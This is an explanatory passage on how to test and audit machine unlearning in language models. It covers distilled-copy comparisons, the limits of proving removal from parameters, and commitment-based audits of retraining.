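A developer could also compare the unlearned model with a distilled copy, a new network trained from random parameters to imitate the unlearned model's output. The copy does not inherit knowledge that this output doesn't reveal. If the unlearned model relearns the material much faster than the copy learns it, the unlearned model probably still had some of that knowledge. The comparison works only if the output used for training reveals none of the material. Even a slightly raised probability for the correct answers could pass some of it on. The copy must also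 be about as capable as the unlearned model, or it might learn more slowly for that reason alone.

### Why the parameters cannot prove removal

These tests can show that knowledge is still in a model, but they cannot show that it is gone, because a better attack might find it. There is also a more basic obstacle to proving that a model was not trained on certain data. Maini and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Anvith Thudi and others that in some cases nobody can verify unlearning, even with a record of the parameters throughout training.

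One reason is that different data can lead to the same parameters. If a training step averages the updates from two examples, updates of 1 and 3 have the same effect as updates of 2 and 2, so the parameters do not show which pair the developer used. A dishonest developer could train on a deleted document and later present a record that lists other texts in its place. Even an honest developer could not prove from the parameters alone that its record was genuine.

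An auditor would therefore need evidence of how the model was retrained. Before retraining, the developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and the order in which it will be used. The auditor could check that the deleted document is not in that data, then repeat a random selection of training steps and compare the results with the saved parameters. Without the early deposit, the developer might be able to choose a substitute batch afterwards that reproduces the same parameters.

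With the sharded training method of Bourtoule and colleagues, the auditor would only need to check the retraining of the affected shards, if the developer had also deposited the original division of the data. For approximate methods such as NPO and RMU, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran the stated procedure, but not that the procedure removes anything. In either case, the auditor would have to search the remaining data for near-copies of the deleted document.
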